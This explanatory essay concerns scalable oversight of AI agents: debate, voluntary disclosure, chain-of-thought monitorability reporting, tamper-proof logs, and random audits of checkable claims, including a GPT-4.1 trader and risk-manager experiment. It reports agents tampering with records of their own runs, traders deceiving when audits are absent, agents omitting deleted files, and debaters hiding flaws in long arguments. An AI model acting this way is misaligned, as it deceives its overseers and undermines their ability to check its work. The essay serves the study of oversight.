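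Both experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate helped when the judge lacked information the debaters had, but the results were mixed when the judge could see everything they saw. The engineer is somewhere in between, because she can open every file but doesn't have time to read them all.

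The assumption about lies can also fail because of obfuscated arguments, a problem Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. A dishonest debater might break the claim that a database change is safe into 500 plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong. The other debater may be confident that the conclusion is false but unable to find the wrong step. The judge then has to weigh a detailed argument against a general doubt. Debate also helps less when both debaters are copies of one model and neither notices the mistake.

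### When silence is bad news

In debate, an opponent reveals the facts that a sender leaves out, but in some markets senders reveal such facts voluntarily. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why in separate 1981 papers. Their argument applies to facts that a sender can hide but can't falsify.

Suppose four developers sell coding agents whose claims of success are true 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of the time. An auditor has certified each figure, and each developer can publish its figure or say nothing. If nobody published, customers would assume the average, 60%, so the developers at 90% and 70% would gain by publishing. Customers would then expect 40% from the two still silent, so the developer at 50% would publish too. Only the developer at 30% would have no reason to publish, and customers would know from its silence that it was the worst.

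This unravelling stops if silence could have an innocent explanation. Suppose each developer has only a 50% chance of having had an audit, and customers can't tell which have. Some silent developers then have no figure to publish, so customers expect an average of 53% from the silent group. A developer with a certified 50% does better by staying silent. Unravelling may also fail because publishing would reveal commercial secrets, or because customers don't infer bad results from silence. In laboratory experiments, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) found that receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence, and that senders took advantage by withholding bad results.

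A disclosure rule can remove the innocent explanations for missing information. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that frontier developers should regularly publish a small set of indicators of how well others can follow their models' reasoning. If every developer had to measure the same things on the same dates, a missing figure would be suspicious. A fixed set also prevents developers from choosing the measurements that make them look best, although they may then neglect anything it leaves out.

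For an individual job, the engineer doesn't have to rely on the agent's disclosure. If a separate program records every command the agent runs, the log is a cue, like the mouse's rustling, rather than a signal that the agent sends. The log will show deleted files whether or not the agent mentions them. But this only works if the agent can't change the log. OpenAI has reported that its agents sometimes tried to tamper with records of their own runs.

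### Spot checks on specific claims

Reading a complete log can take as long as doing the work. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) proposes that agents attach to their explanations a few specific claims that a program can check, and that receivers check some of them at random. In an explanatory equilibrium, explanations remain useful even though checking is limited and both explaining and checking take resources.

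The test used two copies of GPT-4.1, one as a trader and the other as a risk manager. The trader proposed deals, and in one version it also stated whether each deal was a hedge or a speculation, whether two measures of risk were within their limits, and how confident it was. The risk manager audited a proportion of the proposals and normally rejected borderline deals that came without these claims. Each arrangement ran five times, with 200 deals per run.

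With the claims, the risk manager approved more than 96% of borderline deals. Without them, it approved about 9% when there were no audits and none when it audited every deal. When it audited 30% of proposals, the claims raised the combined payoff from 0.13 to 1.61 per borderline deal. Fewer than 1% of approved deals broke the rules.

The experiment's design produced part of this gain, because the risk manager had a rule against approving borderline deals without claims, and every borderline deal was within the limits. Bańka and Chudziak didn't test explanations in ordinary prose, so the experiment can't separate the value of checkable claims from the value of extra information.

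They attribute the low rate of bad approvals largely to the threat of audits, but their own incentive formula makes this doubtful. Let *V* be what the trader gains when a bad deal gets through and *L* what it loses when an audit catches it. If a misleading explanation takes no more effort than an accurate one, the trader no longer gains on average by cheating once the chance of detection reaches *V*/(*V* + *L*). The risk manager audited 30% of proposals, so the chance of detection was at most 30%.

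| Incentives | *V* | *L* | Detection needed to deter cheating | Approved deals that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| High temptation | 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| Strict punishment | 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

The trader should have gained by cheating in the first two rows, most clearly in the second, yet very few bad deals got through. The trader may have been inclined to report accurately whatever the payoffs, or the risk manager's other rules may have stopped bad deals. But Bańka and Chudziak report that a strongly tempted trader was more deceptive when there were no audits, so the audits may have had some effect.

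The results on partial audits have a similar problem. Checking one claim out of four let through about as few bad deals as checking all four, 0.6% compared with 1.0%, which Bańka and Chudziak interpret as deterrence. But audits of a single claim never found anything wrong, while 22% of audits that checked two claims did, so the trader was evidently still sending flawed proposals. The audits also had perfect access to the truth, which an engineer seldom has.

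The format would still be useful for a coding agent. Instead of writing that everything works, the agent could fill in a form with the tests it ran, the number that failed, the test files it changed and the number of files it deleted. A program could compare each answer with the log. If two of ten answers were false, checking three at random would expose at least one false answer 53% of the time. An agent that had deleted files would have to enter a number, so it couldn't mislead the engineer just by leaving the subject out. The form would be less helpful for a claim such as "the code will be easy to maintain", which can't be checked against the log.
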